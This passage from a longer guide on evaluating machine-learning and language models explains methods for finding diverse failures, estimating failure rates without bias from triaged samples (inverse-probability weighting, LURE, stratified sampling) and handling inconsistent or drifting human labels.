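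The factor β is larger when the proxy's results and the surrogate's predictions rise and fall together, and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose β is 0.5, the surrogate predicts an average severity of 0.30 for the n tests, and the proxy's average severity is 0.20 on those tests and 0.40 on the k other nearby tests. The corrected prediction is 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.40, which is higher than the surrogate's because the proxy's average severity is higher on the k other tests. Someone testing a language model could try an automatic judge as the proxy.

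The second term is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The method sorts the tests already run into clusters. Zₓ is the cluster that x would join, which can be "new", and Rₓ is 1 if running x would reveal a new region and 0 otherwise. With H for entropy, the term is

I(Zₓ; Rₓ) = H(Zₓ) − H(Zₓ | Rₓ)

Parashar and colleagues intend the term to favour tests that lie between clusters or far from all of them. However, their formulas don't favour tests that are extremely far from every cluster, because Zₓ is then almost certainly "new" and little uncertainty is left to reduce. With a single cluster, the term is at most 0.53 bits at a distance of twice the cluster's typical radius, and at most 0.004 bits at four times. A very unusual test can therefore rank below a moderately unusual one.

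In practice, the program applies the two terms one after the other instead of adding them. It selects the tests with the highest mutual information, then keeps those whose predicted severity is above a threshold. Finally, it divides these into as many clusters as there are places in the batch and runs the test nearest the centre of each. If the surrogate and the proxy both wrongly predict that a new kind of failure is safe, the second step removes it however unfamiliar it is. This could happen to the compliments in the worked example.

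#### Results on four tasks

The experiments covered four tasks:

| Task | Target system | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | A car's motion planner in a simulation that responds to its actions | Playback of recorded drives |
| SIMPLER | A robot arm picking up a can in a simulator | The same task with different visual settings |
| Quadruped | A real four-legged robot following speed commands | A simulated robot |
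| KITTI | Vision software on real driving images | Synthetic copies of the images |

On nuPlan, about 32% of the tests chosen by the method were failures, compared with about 23% of randomly chosen tests. Its failures were also more spread out than those from the competing methods. On Quadruped, 60% of its tests were failures, compared with 50% for BAMS, a competing method. About 20% of its tests were severe failures, and BAMS found none. But there were only two runs of 30 tests each, so these differences could be due to chance. On SIMPLER, a version without the exploration term did about as well as random selection.

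The KITTI experiment shows that increasing coverage involves a trade-off. The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time and measured coverage as the average squared distance between the failures found.

| Version | Share of tests that failed | Tests per failure | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 4.2 | 0.78 |
| Without mutual information | 30% | 3.3 | 0.60 |
| Without mutual information or clustering | 32% | 3.1 | 0.48 |
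| Mutual information only | 11% | 9.1 | 0.91 |
| Without the proxy, same number of samples | 14% | 7.1 | 0.79 |

The full method needed about a third more tests per failure than the version without mutual information or clustering, but the failures it found were much more varied. Searching for novelty alone needed about three times as many tests per failure. The proxy clearly helped on KITTI but not on nuPlan, where it was only weakly correlated with the surrogate in the regions where failures occurred. Removing the proxy on nuPlan raised the share of failures from 32% to 35% and slightly lowered coverage.

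All these results depend on distances between tests. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do worse if the numbers describing a test don't capture the differences that affect behaviour. For example, if an embedding places compliments that the model fails on next to ordinary complaints, neither a coverage score nor mutual information will identify the compliments as new.

### Searching broadly as well as deeply

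If a kind of failure is missing from the pool, the tester needs new tests. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that generates them in two ways. Its broad search, Macro, sorts earlier tests into clusters, shows a language model one typical test from each and asks it for a test on a different topic. Its deep search, Micro, changes details of an earlier test, such as a name or an attribute, to see whether similar tests also fail.

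ProbeLLM alternates between the two, using a rule that adds a bonus for options it has tried less often:

value = failure rate so far + β × √(log N ÷ n)

N is the number of tries across all the options, n is the number for this option, and β sets the size of the bonus. Suppose β is 0.5, one option has produced 20 failures in 40 tries, and another has produced 1 failure in 4 tries. Their values are 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 and 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74, so ProbeLLM tries the second option next, despite its lower failure rate. ProbeLLM uses the same rule to choose which earlier test to build on, and it limits the number of new tests from each one to prevent the search from staying in one place.

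Huang and colleagues describe the goal with a score that counts at most m failures of each kind. Optimising this score directly is difficult, so they use it to guide the design. If m is 10 in the worked example, the 80 failures of kind A among the 200 flagged tests score only 10. A typical random 200 contains 16 failures of kind A and 4 of kind B, which score 14.

A tester can apply the same limit by hand. Finding ten failures of kind A takes about 17 labels at the first batch's failure rate. If the tester then uses the other 183 of 200 labels on random set-aside tests, the chance of finding a failure of kind B is more than 99%. But the tester would find about 15 failures in total instead of 80, which may be too few for retraining the target model. The tester also has to note the kind of each failure while labelling.

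Huang and colleagues tested 12 language models, running 100 tests for each of five benchmarks per model. To compare the variety of failures, they sorted those from ProbeLLM and those from the original benchmarks into clusters:

| Target model | Clusters from benchmarks | Clusters from ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 11 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 18 |

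For Llama, each set of clusters contained about 240 failures, so the larger number of clusters isn't just due to more failures. The deep search may account for some of the extra clusters, since many variations on one question could form a small cluster of their own. The researchers found no consistent relationship between the error rate and the balance of broad and deep search, but this doesn't show whether a larger share of broad search finds more kinds of failure.

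ProbeLLM uses no human labels during the search. It generates only tests with a definite right answer, checks that answer with web searches and code, and has another model judge the output. Human reviewers found about 94% of the reference answers correct. If the tests needed a person's judgement, the tester would have to label all 500 for each model.

### Can cluster counts mislead?

The number of clusters is a convenient measure of diversity, but it tends to rise with the number of failures. Across the 12 models in the ProbeLLM study, it correlated with the error rate at 0.864. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that weaker models fail in more ways. Another explanation is that every model got the same number of tests, so weaker models produced more failures to cluster. A tester comparing two models or methods should therefore cluster the same number of failures from each.

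Clustering can also hide rare kinds of failure. The program in the study groups failures only where they are dense and labels the rest "noise". For the five models with published figures, 32 to 51% of ProbeLLM's failures were labelled noise. If the tester has found only two failures of kind B and the smallest permitted cluster is three, both will be labelled noise and the count will not change.

Which failures are grouped together also depends on the clustering settings. Huang and colleagues tried different minimum cluster sizes and density requirements on four models. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting did so under an average of 55 to 82% of the settings, depending on the model. They consider this stable, but for the model with the lowest average, nearly half of the settings separated a typical pair.

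The clusters depend on what is embedded. Embeddings of the inputs alone tend to group failures by topic, so one cause that affects five topics can look like five kinds of failure. To reduce this problem, ProbeLLM embeds each input together with a description of what the target model got wrong. A language model then names each cluster after being given typical failures, failures at the cluster's edge and the most similar tests that passed. The passing tests help prevent names that are too broad, such as "compliments" when only compliments with a negation fail.

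#### Other measures of diversity

Parashar and colleagues used the average distance between failures, which can be high even when there are only two kinds of failure and the rest are copies. For example, if ten failures lie along a line with five at each end, the average squared distance between them is more than twice what it would be if they were evenly spaced.

In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask questions about photos that another model would answer wrongly. One version earned a reward only for valid questions that caused failures. The other versions earned more if the question differed in meaning from earlier failures on the same photo, or if its first two words were less common. The Vendi score in the table estimates the number of distinct questions, so copies don't raise it. Entropy measures the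 variety of opening words.

| Reward | Failure rate | Vendi score | Entropy of opening words | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 66.7% | 59.3 | 0.16 | 108 |
| Failures and new meanings | 56.5% | 68.5 | 0.19 | 118 |
| Failures, new meanings and new openings | 47.6% | 65.0 | 0.53 | 126 |

The version with the highest failure rate tested the fewest skills, mostly because it kept reusing a few types of question. The diversity measures rank some versions differently. The last version tested more skills than the second but had a lower Vendi score. Another version, which first learned from existing sets of questions, had a Vendi score of 85.4 but tested only 109 skills, the same number as a model with no special training.

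The number of skills includes every skill tested by more than 20 questions, whether or not the model answered them correctly. Jain and colleagues' method rewarded diversity, but they list six skills that it still missed and simpler methods tested. One was recognising waveforms, on which the model being tested failed about 26% of the time.

Developers with a fixed list of tasks can avoid clustering by counting the tasks with at least one failure. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) did this for AI agents that serve simulated customers. Its tool, DIVERT, saves a conversation partway through and resumes it with a different reply from the customer. In the airline tasks, four full conversations per task revealed 40 failing tasks, and six revealed the same number. Four full conversations and two resumed ones revealed 42, with less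 computing than six full ones.

Nakash and colleagues also found that a more efficient search can find failures in fewer tasks. Letting a model choose where to resume raised the number of failures per 100,000 tokens of agent output from 13.6 to 15.1, but the number of failing tasks fell from 78 to 75. When the tool also generated several replies and used the one most unlike the original, the figures rose to 16.2 failures and 81 tasks. These differences are small, and the number of failing tasks doesn't show how many different reasons there were for the failures.

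A tester still has to read some failures to decide how many kinds there are. Those that a clustering program labels as noise are a good place to start, because a newly discovered kind has too few known examples to form a cluster.

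## Can a failure rate be estimated from tests that triage selected?

A tester may need to know how often the target model fails, for example to decide whether a new version is better than the old one. After triage, most of the tester's labels are for tests the classifier ranked high, which fail much more often than the rest of the pool. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that finding more failures does not necessarily make the set of failures more representative. The tester can still estimate the failure rate from these labels if every test had some chance of selection and the tester knows that chance.

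### Removing the bias

Suppose the tester in the worked example labels 40 of the 200 flagged tests and 40 of the 800 set-aside tests, choosing at random within each group. On average, 16 of the flagged tests and one of the set-aside tests fail. The failure rate among the labelled tests is then 17 in 80, or 21%, although the true rate is 10%. This estimate is too high because flagged tests make up half of the labels but only a fifth of the pool.

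Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of the pool corrects this:

0.2 × 16/40 + 0.8 × 1/40 = 0.08 + 0.02 = 10%

The tester can also do the calculation test by test. Each flagged test had a one-in-five chance of selection, so it stands for five tests. Each set-aside test had a one-in-twenty chance, so it stands for 20. With 16 failures among the selected flagged tests and one among the selected set-aside tests, the estimated number of failures is 16 × 5 + 1 × 20 = 100 among the 1,000 tests. This method is called inverse-probability weighting, and it also works when every test has a different chance of selection.

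The weighted estimate is right on average, but a single estimate can be far from the true rate. Each failure among the 40 set-aside tests adds two percentage points to the estimate, and the tester has a 35% chance of finding none.

No weighting can recover the failure rate if the set-aside tests have no chance of selection. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that the estimate then falls short, on average, by the number of failures among the set-aside tests divided by the size of the pool. Here that is 20 ÷ 1,000, so the tester would get 8% instead of 10%. The tester can't add back the missing two points, because labels on flagged tests don't show how many set-aside tests fail.

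Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate applies only to the pool of candidate tests. If a tool such as AdaTest built the pool by searching for failures, the pool's failure rate will probably be much higher than the rate in ordinary use. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, the tester needs a pool drawn at random from real inputs.

### Active testing and the levelled estimator

In active testing, each test's chance of selection can change after every label. Kossen and colleagues use a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the correct answer to each unlabelled test and, from that, how likely the target model is to be wrong. A program converts these predictions into chances of selection and draws a test, which a person labels. The program can then retrain the surrogate and draw again. A triage classifier, which predicts failures directly, can replace the surrogate.

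The weights are harder to calculate than in the two-group example, because the program never draws the same test twice. Every draw is from a slightly smaller pool, with new chances. Farquhar and colleagues derived weights that allow for this. Their levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, is

R̂ = (v₁L₁ + v₂L₂ + … + v_M L_M) ÷ M

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × qₘ) − 1]

The symbols have these meanings:

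- R̂ is the estimated failure rate.
- N is the number of tests in the pool, and M is the number the tester will label.
- m is a test's place in the order of labelling, from 1 to M.
- Lₘ is the loss on that test, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.
- qₘ is the chance of selection that the test had when the program drew it.
- vₘ is the weight of its result.

Before draw m, N − m + 1 tests remain. If the program chose at random, each would have a chance of 1/(N − m + 1), so the square bracket would be zero, every weight would be 1 and LURE would be the ordinary average. A test with a chance higher than 1/(N − m + 1) gets a weight below 1, and one with a lower chance gets a weight above 1.

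Suppose the tester will label 80 of the 1,000 tests, and each flagged test has a 0.4% chance of being drawn first, while each set-aside test has a 0.025% chance. The first result gets a weight of about 0.31 if the test is flagged and 3.8 if it is set aside.

The estimator is "levelled" because a test's average weight is the same wherever it falls in the drawing order. A simpler version by the same researchers gave more weight to tests drawn early. Both are unbiased, meaning that their average over many repetitions equals the pool's true failure rate. A bad surrogate doesn't bias them, but it makes each estimate less precise.

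Kossen and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. It needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on simpler sets of images, and about half as many on a harder set with 100 classes. The choice of surrogate mattered. In one experiment, using the target model's own uncertainty to set the chances gave worse estimates than random sampling, probably because that uncertainty was a poor guide to the model's errors. A random forest, a simple model of a different type, worked best. A triage classifier has a similar advantage because it learns from the tester's labels and doesn't have to share the target model's confidence.

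### How likely should each test be to be selected?

Ideally, each test's chance of selection would be proportional to its loss. In the worked example, each of the 100 failures would have a 1% chance of being drawn first, and the passes would have no chance. The first test would then be a failure with a weight of 1 ÷ (1,000 × 0.01) = 0.1, so a single label would give the exact failure rate of 10%. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the estimate is exact for any number of labels. The tester can't select tests this way in practice, because they would need to know beforehand which tests fail.

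Active testing therefore selects tests by their predicted chance of failing. It picks likely failures more often but gives each one less weight in the estimate, which ideally keeps the estimate steady.

When the labels are uncertain, however, a slightly different rule is better. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) recommends selecting tests in proportion to the root-mean-square loss, the square root of the expected squared loss. For a loss of 0 or 1, this is the square root of the chance of failing. Three tests with failure chances of 90%, 50% and 10% would have selection chances in the ratio 3 to 2.2 to 1, instead of 9 to 5 to 1. Unlikely failures come up more often under this rule, so each one has a smaller weight.

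The difference is large in the worked example if the classifier correctly gives every flagged test a 40% chance of failing and every set-aside test a 2.5% chance. The table shows how each rule would then divide 80 labels between the two groups. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. It is calculated here for random samples within each group, except in the first row.

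| Rule | Flagged | Set aside | Failures found | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the whole pool | 16 | 64 | 8 | 3.2 points |
| Proportional to the chance of failing | 64 | 16 | 26 | 3.3 points |
| Proportional to its square root | 40 | 40 | 17 | 2.4 points |
| Top of the ranking only | 80 | 0 | about 45 | no valid estimate |

Sampling tests in proportion to their chance of failing finds three times as many failures as random sampling but estimates the failure rate no better. The square-root rule finds fewer failures but gives a better estimate. Always taking the top-ranked tests finds the most failures, but the other tests then have no chance of being selected.

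*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) proved that finding a failure and estimating the failure rate call for different tests of AI agents in simulated environments. The fastest way to find a failure is to keep running the agent in the situation where it is most likely to fail. A tester estimating the failure rate should instead sample situations in proportion to their usual frequency multiplied by the square root of the failure probability. In one experiment, where a simulated human figure had to stay standing, random testing needed about 110,000 attempts to find a fall, while a search guided by a failure predictor needed 33. The researchers trained the predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often.

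### A fixed surrogate for language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of compute when the surrogate is a large language model. Berrada and colleagues instead made a surrogate by putting a few labelled examples in a language model's prompt, and did not update it afterwards. They used it to evaluate versions of Llama 2 on four classification tasks, such as recognising hate speech.

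LURE reduced squared error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling, across tasks, models and budgets of up to 400 labels. Under random sampling, squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the gain is similar to having one and a half times as many random labels. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for a target model ten times as large. Active testing did badly in one setting, and the researchers traced this to mislabelled examples in the dataset.

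A tester who runs active testing once also needs to know how far to trust the result. Berrada and colleagues estimate the estimator's mean squared error by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses and measuring how much their average varies. Their approximate 95% intervals for this error contained the true value 88% of the time, and about 94% in most runs with at least 100 labels. These intervals show how well active testing is working, but they don't give a range for the failure rate.

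The study also measured how much probability the target model gave to the correct answer, instead of counting passes and failures. A model that always puts 60% on the correct answer has no failures but still has a nonzero loss. The 32% may therefore not apply to a tester who wants a failure rate.

### When a few huge weights dominate

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to models that write out their answers. LURE did not beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks.

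They first measured the surrogate's uncertainty about each successive word or part of a word. This uncertainty can be high even when the likely answers differ only in wording. They then switched to semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about the meaning, but LURE still failed. They attribute this to the surrogate sometimes being confident on questions where the target model is not. LURE rarely selects these questions, so when it does select one and the target's answer is wrong, that answer gets an enormous weight.

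Suppose a test in the pool of 1,000 has a hundredth of the chance of being drawn that it would have under random selection. If it is the first of 80 tests drawn, its weight is about 92. If it fails, it adds 92 ÷ 80, or 115 percentage points, to the estimated failure rate. The estimate would then exceed 100%, although the average over many repetitions would still be correct.

The usual protection is to mix in some random selection. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking a random test with a small fixed probability and otherwise following any rule the tester likes. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) pick at random with probability one half. Every remaining test then has at least half the chance it would have under purely random selection, so its weight cannot exceed 2.

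Even this may not be enough when failures are very rare. Wu and colleagues' method combines the labels already collected with a model's predictions for all the other items, then uses weighted results to correct the prediction errors. In one experiment, they estimated the fraud rate among 142,404 card transactions, 223 of which were fraudulent. With about 3,560 labels, the method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 64.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for random sampling.

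Wu and colleagues suspect that the model's confident mistakes made the problem worse. The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%. A sample that misses all 39 gives an estimate that is too low, and because the sample contains no large corrections, the estimate also looks more precise than it is. The compliments in the worked example could have the same effect, since the triage classifier is confident that they pass.

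The predictions can be useful when they are good. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues subtract a multiple of

predicted loss − average predicted loss over the pool

from each true loss before applying LURE's weights. These adjustments add up to zero over the whole pool, so a fixed multiple introduces no bias. With the best multiple, the variance falls by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the LURE estimate and the weighted average of the adjustments. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) also takes prices into account, and derives rules for when to pay an expensive rater and when to rely on a cheap one.

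### Stratified sampling and Neyman allocation

Liu and colleagues replaced LURE with stratified sampling, the method used in the two-group example at the start of this section. The tester divides the pool into groups, called strata, labels a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by the group's size. All the tests in a group have the same chance of selection, so a mistaken prediction about one test cannot give that test an enormous weight. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, as long as the tester labels at least one test from each group.

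How precise it is depends on how the tester divides the labels. The best division, known as Neyman allocation, gives group h a number of labels

mₕ ∝ Nₕ × σₕ

where Nₕ is the number of tests in the group and σₕ is the standard deviation of their losses. For pass-or-fail tests with a failure rate p, σ is √(p(1 − p)). Large groups get more labels, and so do groups with a mixture of passes and failures. A group in which every test passes needs hardly any.

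In the worked example, σ is 0.49 for the flagged tests and 0.156 for the set-aside tests. Multiplying by the group sizes gives 98 and 125, so 35 of the 80 labels go to flagged tests and 45 to set-aside tests. The standard error is 2.4 points, about the same as with 40 labels in each group. Random sampling would need about 140 labels to achieve the same error.

The tester doesn't know σ before labelling, so Liu and colleagues approximate it in four steps:

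1. A smaller language model, the surrogate, answers each question ten times. The program calculates the semantic entropy of the answers, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers with a given meaning. Ten identical answers give 0, and a split of seven to three gives 0.61. It also records the share that agree with the most common answer.
2. The program puts all questions with an entropy of 0 in one group and divides the others into four groups by entropy.
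3. It divides the labels in the proportions mₕ ∝ Nₕ × (√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) + δ), where pₕ is the average level of agreement in the group and δ is 0.75.
4. It draws random questions within each group and weights the results by group size.

The constant δ ensures that a group still gets labels even when the surrogate is completely consistent. It also limits how unevenly the labels are divided. The square root is at most 0.5, so apart from rounding, no group gets more than 1.25 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.67, times as many labels per question as another.

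The table shows how many labels random sampling and the new method needed for the same squared error.

| Benchmark | Target model | Random sampling | Stratified method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, academic subjects | Qwen-3.5 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, harder reasoning | Qwen-3.5 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate science | GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench, questions about images | Qwen-3-VL 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

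The average saving is 22.9%. A further experiment on MMLU-Redux shows where it comes from. Grouping the questions and dividing the labels among them by group size alone reduced the squared error to 91.4% of the error with random sampling. The approximate Neyman division reduced it to 83.7%, and a division based on the true standard deviations reduced it to 82.8%. Dividing the labels better could therefore add very little, so any large improvement would have to come from better groups.

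A triage classifier might supply them, because it learns from the target model's actual failures, whereas Liu and colleagues used only the surrogate's consistency. They also tested only questions whose answers a program can extract and check. They warn that for open-ended text, errors in judging the answers can hide the estimator's errors.

### Changing the task instead of the estimator

*Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) keeps LURE but selects multiple-choice questions by asking the target model a true-or-false question about each one. The options in a multiple-choice test differ from one question to the next, which makes it hard to compare a model's uncertainty about two questions. The program takes the second most probable answer to each question, has GPT-4o turn it into a statement, and asks the target model whether the statement is true or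 false. It then uses the probabilities of "true" and "false" to set each question's chance of selection.

The best version had an error about 40% lower than random sampling, averaged over two sets of medical questions and one of school science questions. When the researchers selected questions from one of the medical sets without turning them into statements, every rule they tested did worse than random sampling.

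The evidence for this method is weaker than for stratified sampling. Of the nine selection rules compared, seven did worse on average than random sampling. Selecting by the target model's uncertainty about the statement nearly doubled the error. The results are averages of ten runs, whereas Liu and colleagues used 3,000.

It is also unclear why the best rule works. Its score is

−½ log P(true) − ½ log P(false)

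This is 0.69 when the model is evenly split and 2.3 when it is 99% sure, so the formula favours confident answers. The paper describes the formula as giving less weight to questions on which the model is deceptively confident.

Extreme weights led to large errors here too. One of the nine rules picked a cluster of questions at random and then a question within it, so some questions had a very small chance of being selected. On one medical set, LURE's error with this rule was about three times that of an unweighted average, even though that average is biased. No study has directly compared the true-or-false method with stratified sampling, but a tester with a small budget has more reason to trust stratified sampling.

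### Dividing one budget between finding and estimating

A tester who wants both a list of failures and a failure rate can spend part of the budget on each. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) split a budget of model runs this way in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. Their program uses some runs to learn which of these values cause failures. It then samples mostly from those values and weights the results to estimate the failure rate. It also mixes in samples from the original distribution to limit the weights.

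The method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for the same precision. The gain was large because the failures were rare and highly concentrated. In one problem, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. A program could check every answer, so the method reduced computing, not human labelling.

With human labels, a tester can use a simpler method that needs no individual weights. The tester first reads tests from the top of the ranking to find failures, then labels a random sample of all the tests still unread. The estimated failure rate is

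(failures found from the ranking + number of unread tests × failure rate in the random sample) ÷ size of the pool

Suppose the first stage finds 80 failures among the 200 flagged tests, and the second stage finds two in a random audit sample of 100 from the 800 tests set aside. The estimated failure rate is then (80 + 800 × 0.02) ÷ 1,000, or 9.6%. The first-stage failures are counted but not used to estimate failures among other tests, so the tester can choose first-stage tests in any way, including by hunch, and retrain the classifier as often as they like, provided the audit sample is random.

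The table shows different ways to divide 300 labels in the worked example. It uses the four batches of flagged tests described earlier and assumes that the next 100 tests in the ranking contain no failures.

| Labels from the top of the ranking | Random labels | Failures found, on average | Standard error | Chance of meeting kind B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30 | 1.4 points | over 99% |
| 100 | 200 | 65 | 1.2 points | 99% |
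| 200 | 100 | 82.5 | 1.2 points | 93% |
| 250 | 50 | 81.3 | 1.7 points | 75% |
| 300 | 0 | 80 | no valid estimate | 0% |

Finding more failures need not make the estimate of their rate worse. A tester who reads the 200 flagged tests finds nearly three times as many failures as one who labels at random, and gets a slightly better estimate, because the results are then known for the part of the pool where most failures are. Reading further down the ranking finds no more failures and leaves fewer labels for the random sample.

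A tester can't know the figures in this table in advance, but can reserve a third of the labels for the random sample and move more there if the ranked tests stop turning up failures. With 100 random labels, the standard error after reading the flagged tests is 1.2 points. Halving it would take about 290 random labels.

If a failing compliment in the random sample leads the tester to other failing compliments, the tester should not add them to the 80 failures in the formula. The random sample already represents them, so adding them would count them twice.

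## What if the testers' labels are inconsistent or wrong?

Estimates of recall and failure rates assume that every user label is correct, but some labels are mistakes, and people who judge the same test twice sometimes give different answers. The triage classifier learns what counts as a failure from these labels, so it also learns their errors and inconsistencies.

### How often people disagree with themselves

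*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016), a talk by a Microsoft researcher, describes an experiment in which nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, an expert's two sets of labels matched on 81.7% of the pages. The experiment was part of research by Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues on "concept evolution", their term for how people's idea of a category changes while they label (*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, 2014).

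For six of the nine experts, the changes were more than random slips, according to a test of symmetry, which compares the number of changes in each direction. If someone changed 37 of 200 yes-or-no labels through carelessness, about half the changes should go each way. A split of 27 to 10 would come up by chance less than 1% of the time, so it would suggest that the person's standard had changed.

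In *Consistency is Key* (2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues found that people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A tester should be more consistent than that on the worked example's pool of 1,000 tests if most of them are clear passes.

A tester's inconsistency limits how accurate a classifier can appear. Suppose the tester has a settled view of every test, and each label departs from that view at random with probability e. Two sessions then agree on a share of the tests equal to

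(1 − e)² + e²

because the labels match when both are right or both are wrong. Agreement of 81.7% implies that e is about 10%. A classifier that always predicted the settled view would therefore match only 90% of the labels from one session. With the 25% inconsistency in *Consistency is Key*, it would match about 85%.

The classifier can still be more accurate than it appears. Random labelling mistakes partly cancel out over many labels, so its predictions may be closer to the tester's settled view than the labels from any one session. This doesn't happen if the tester's standard has shifted, because the errors are then all in the same direction.

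### Standards that shift during labelling

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, saw participants' grading standards change within a single session. Nine practitioners tried EvalGen, a tool that builds automatic checks for a language model's outputs and selects those that best match the user's grades. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, and participants graded some of its answers as good or bad.

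Grading the answers changed the criteria that participants were using to grade them, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad answer, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's behaviour. Two of them at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. One instead twice gave a bad grade to an answer they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

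The study shows that writing the criteria down first doesn't prevent drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The study is too small to show how many labels are affected.

#### What drift does to the classifier

Suppose the tester in the worked example starts by labelling "fail" whenever the sentiment classifier calls a sentence about identity negative. After 20 complaints such as "I am tired of being silenced", the tester decides that the sentiment classifier is right to call these negative, and labels the next ten "pass". The triage classifier now has 30 similar tests, 20 labelled "fail" and ten labelled "pass". The embeddings don't record which labels came first. A classifier that estimates probabilities would put the next complaint's chance of failing at about two-thirds, although the tester would now pass it every time. It would take more than ten further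 passes to bring that estimate below 50%.

AdaVision has the same weakness, because it gives old and new labels equal weight. Outdated labels also affect which tests it draws for its next search. If the target model was 90% confident in an output that the tester would now pass, an old "fail" label makes AdaVision 19 times as likely to draw that test as it should be.

Drift in the tester's standard can look like a problem with the embeddings, since both leave tests with near-identical embeddings but opposite labels. The tester can tell which it is by relabelling the older tests. If the labels now agree, the standard had shifted, but if they still differ, the embeddings are probably missing a difference that matters.

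A tester who becomes more lenient can also make a new version of the target model look better than the old one. To avoid this, the tester can label outputs from both versions together, in random order and without knowing which is which.

#### Detecting and correcting drift

A simple check is to mix 20 previously labelled tests into a new batch, with their old labels hidden. If six labels change, all from "fail" to "pass", the testers' standard has probably shifted, because six random errors would all be in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

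Correcting old labels is easier if the tester has sorted the labelled items into groups. In structured labelling, which Kulesza and colleagues proposed, people create named groups within each category. A tester might put "complaints that mention identity" under "fail" and later move the whole group to "pass" in one step. An assisted version recommends groups and shows similar items. Amershi reports that people labelled more consistently this way than with ordinary labelling and also revised more of their labels, so the greater consistency did not come from sticking to their first decisions.

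### A "Not Sure" label

AdaTest let users judge the target model's output only as "pass" or "fail". Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues added a third option, "Not Sure", in a new version, AdaTest++ (*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, 2023). The program moves tests marked "Not Sure" to a separate folder, where the user can review them together.

Rastogi and colleagues give three reasons for the change: users' standards evolve as they label, people often disagree about language that touches on social questions, and no task description covers every possible input. AdaTest++ also lets users request tests in plain language and displays their topics as a tree, with the number of passes and failures in each.

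Six practitioners from a large technology company each used the tool unaided for 30 minutes. Three looked for identity-based bias in Microsoft's sentiment classifier, and the other three looked for wrong answers from a question-answering bot built on GPT-3. The table shows the average number of tests each person saved.

| Target model | Fail | Pass | Not sure | Share not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
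| Sentiment classifier | 27.6 | 24.0 | 1.6 | 3% |
| Question-answering bot | 19.6 | 21.3 | 6.3 | 13% |

The participants created 27 topics, 26 of them distinct, ranging from Catholicism and IT work to the bot's mistakes in arithmetic. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether "Not Sure" made the labels more consistent or helped people find more topics.

The uncertain cases often exposed gaps in the task description. One participant was unsure whether "positive" was the right label for a sentence about a single mother working to support her children. Another told the bot that 2 times 8 is 18 and 3 times 8 is 27, then asked for 4 times 8. The bot answered 32, which is correct arithmetic but ignores the false statements in the question. The developers may have to decide what the model should do in such cases before anyone can label them.

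A tester can leave "Not Sure" tests out of the classifier's training data until somebody resolves them, but shouldn't drop them from an audit sample. Suppose an audit of 100 of the 800 set-aside tests finds two failures and three uncertain cases. Counting the uncertain cases as passes gives an estimate of 16 missed failures and a recall of 83%. Counting them as failures gives 40 missed failures and a recall of 67%. Reporting both figures shows how much the estimates depend on the unresolved cases.

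Participants also left out labels they were sure of. Two people looking for arithmetic mistakes didn't save the questions the bot answered correctly. A classifier trained on such a collection could learn that every arithmetic question is a failure.

### Whose labels train the classifier?

Two testers can each be sure of their labels and still disagree. In the EvalGen study, two participants both had a rule against hashtags. Given a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave out Nike, while the other wanted it to list "Nike" without the hash sign. A classifier trained on both people's labels would learn neither standard. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) point out in *Revolt* that vague instructions cause this kind of inconsistency, and that screening out poor workers doesn't solve it.

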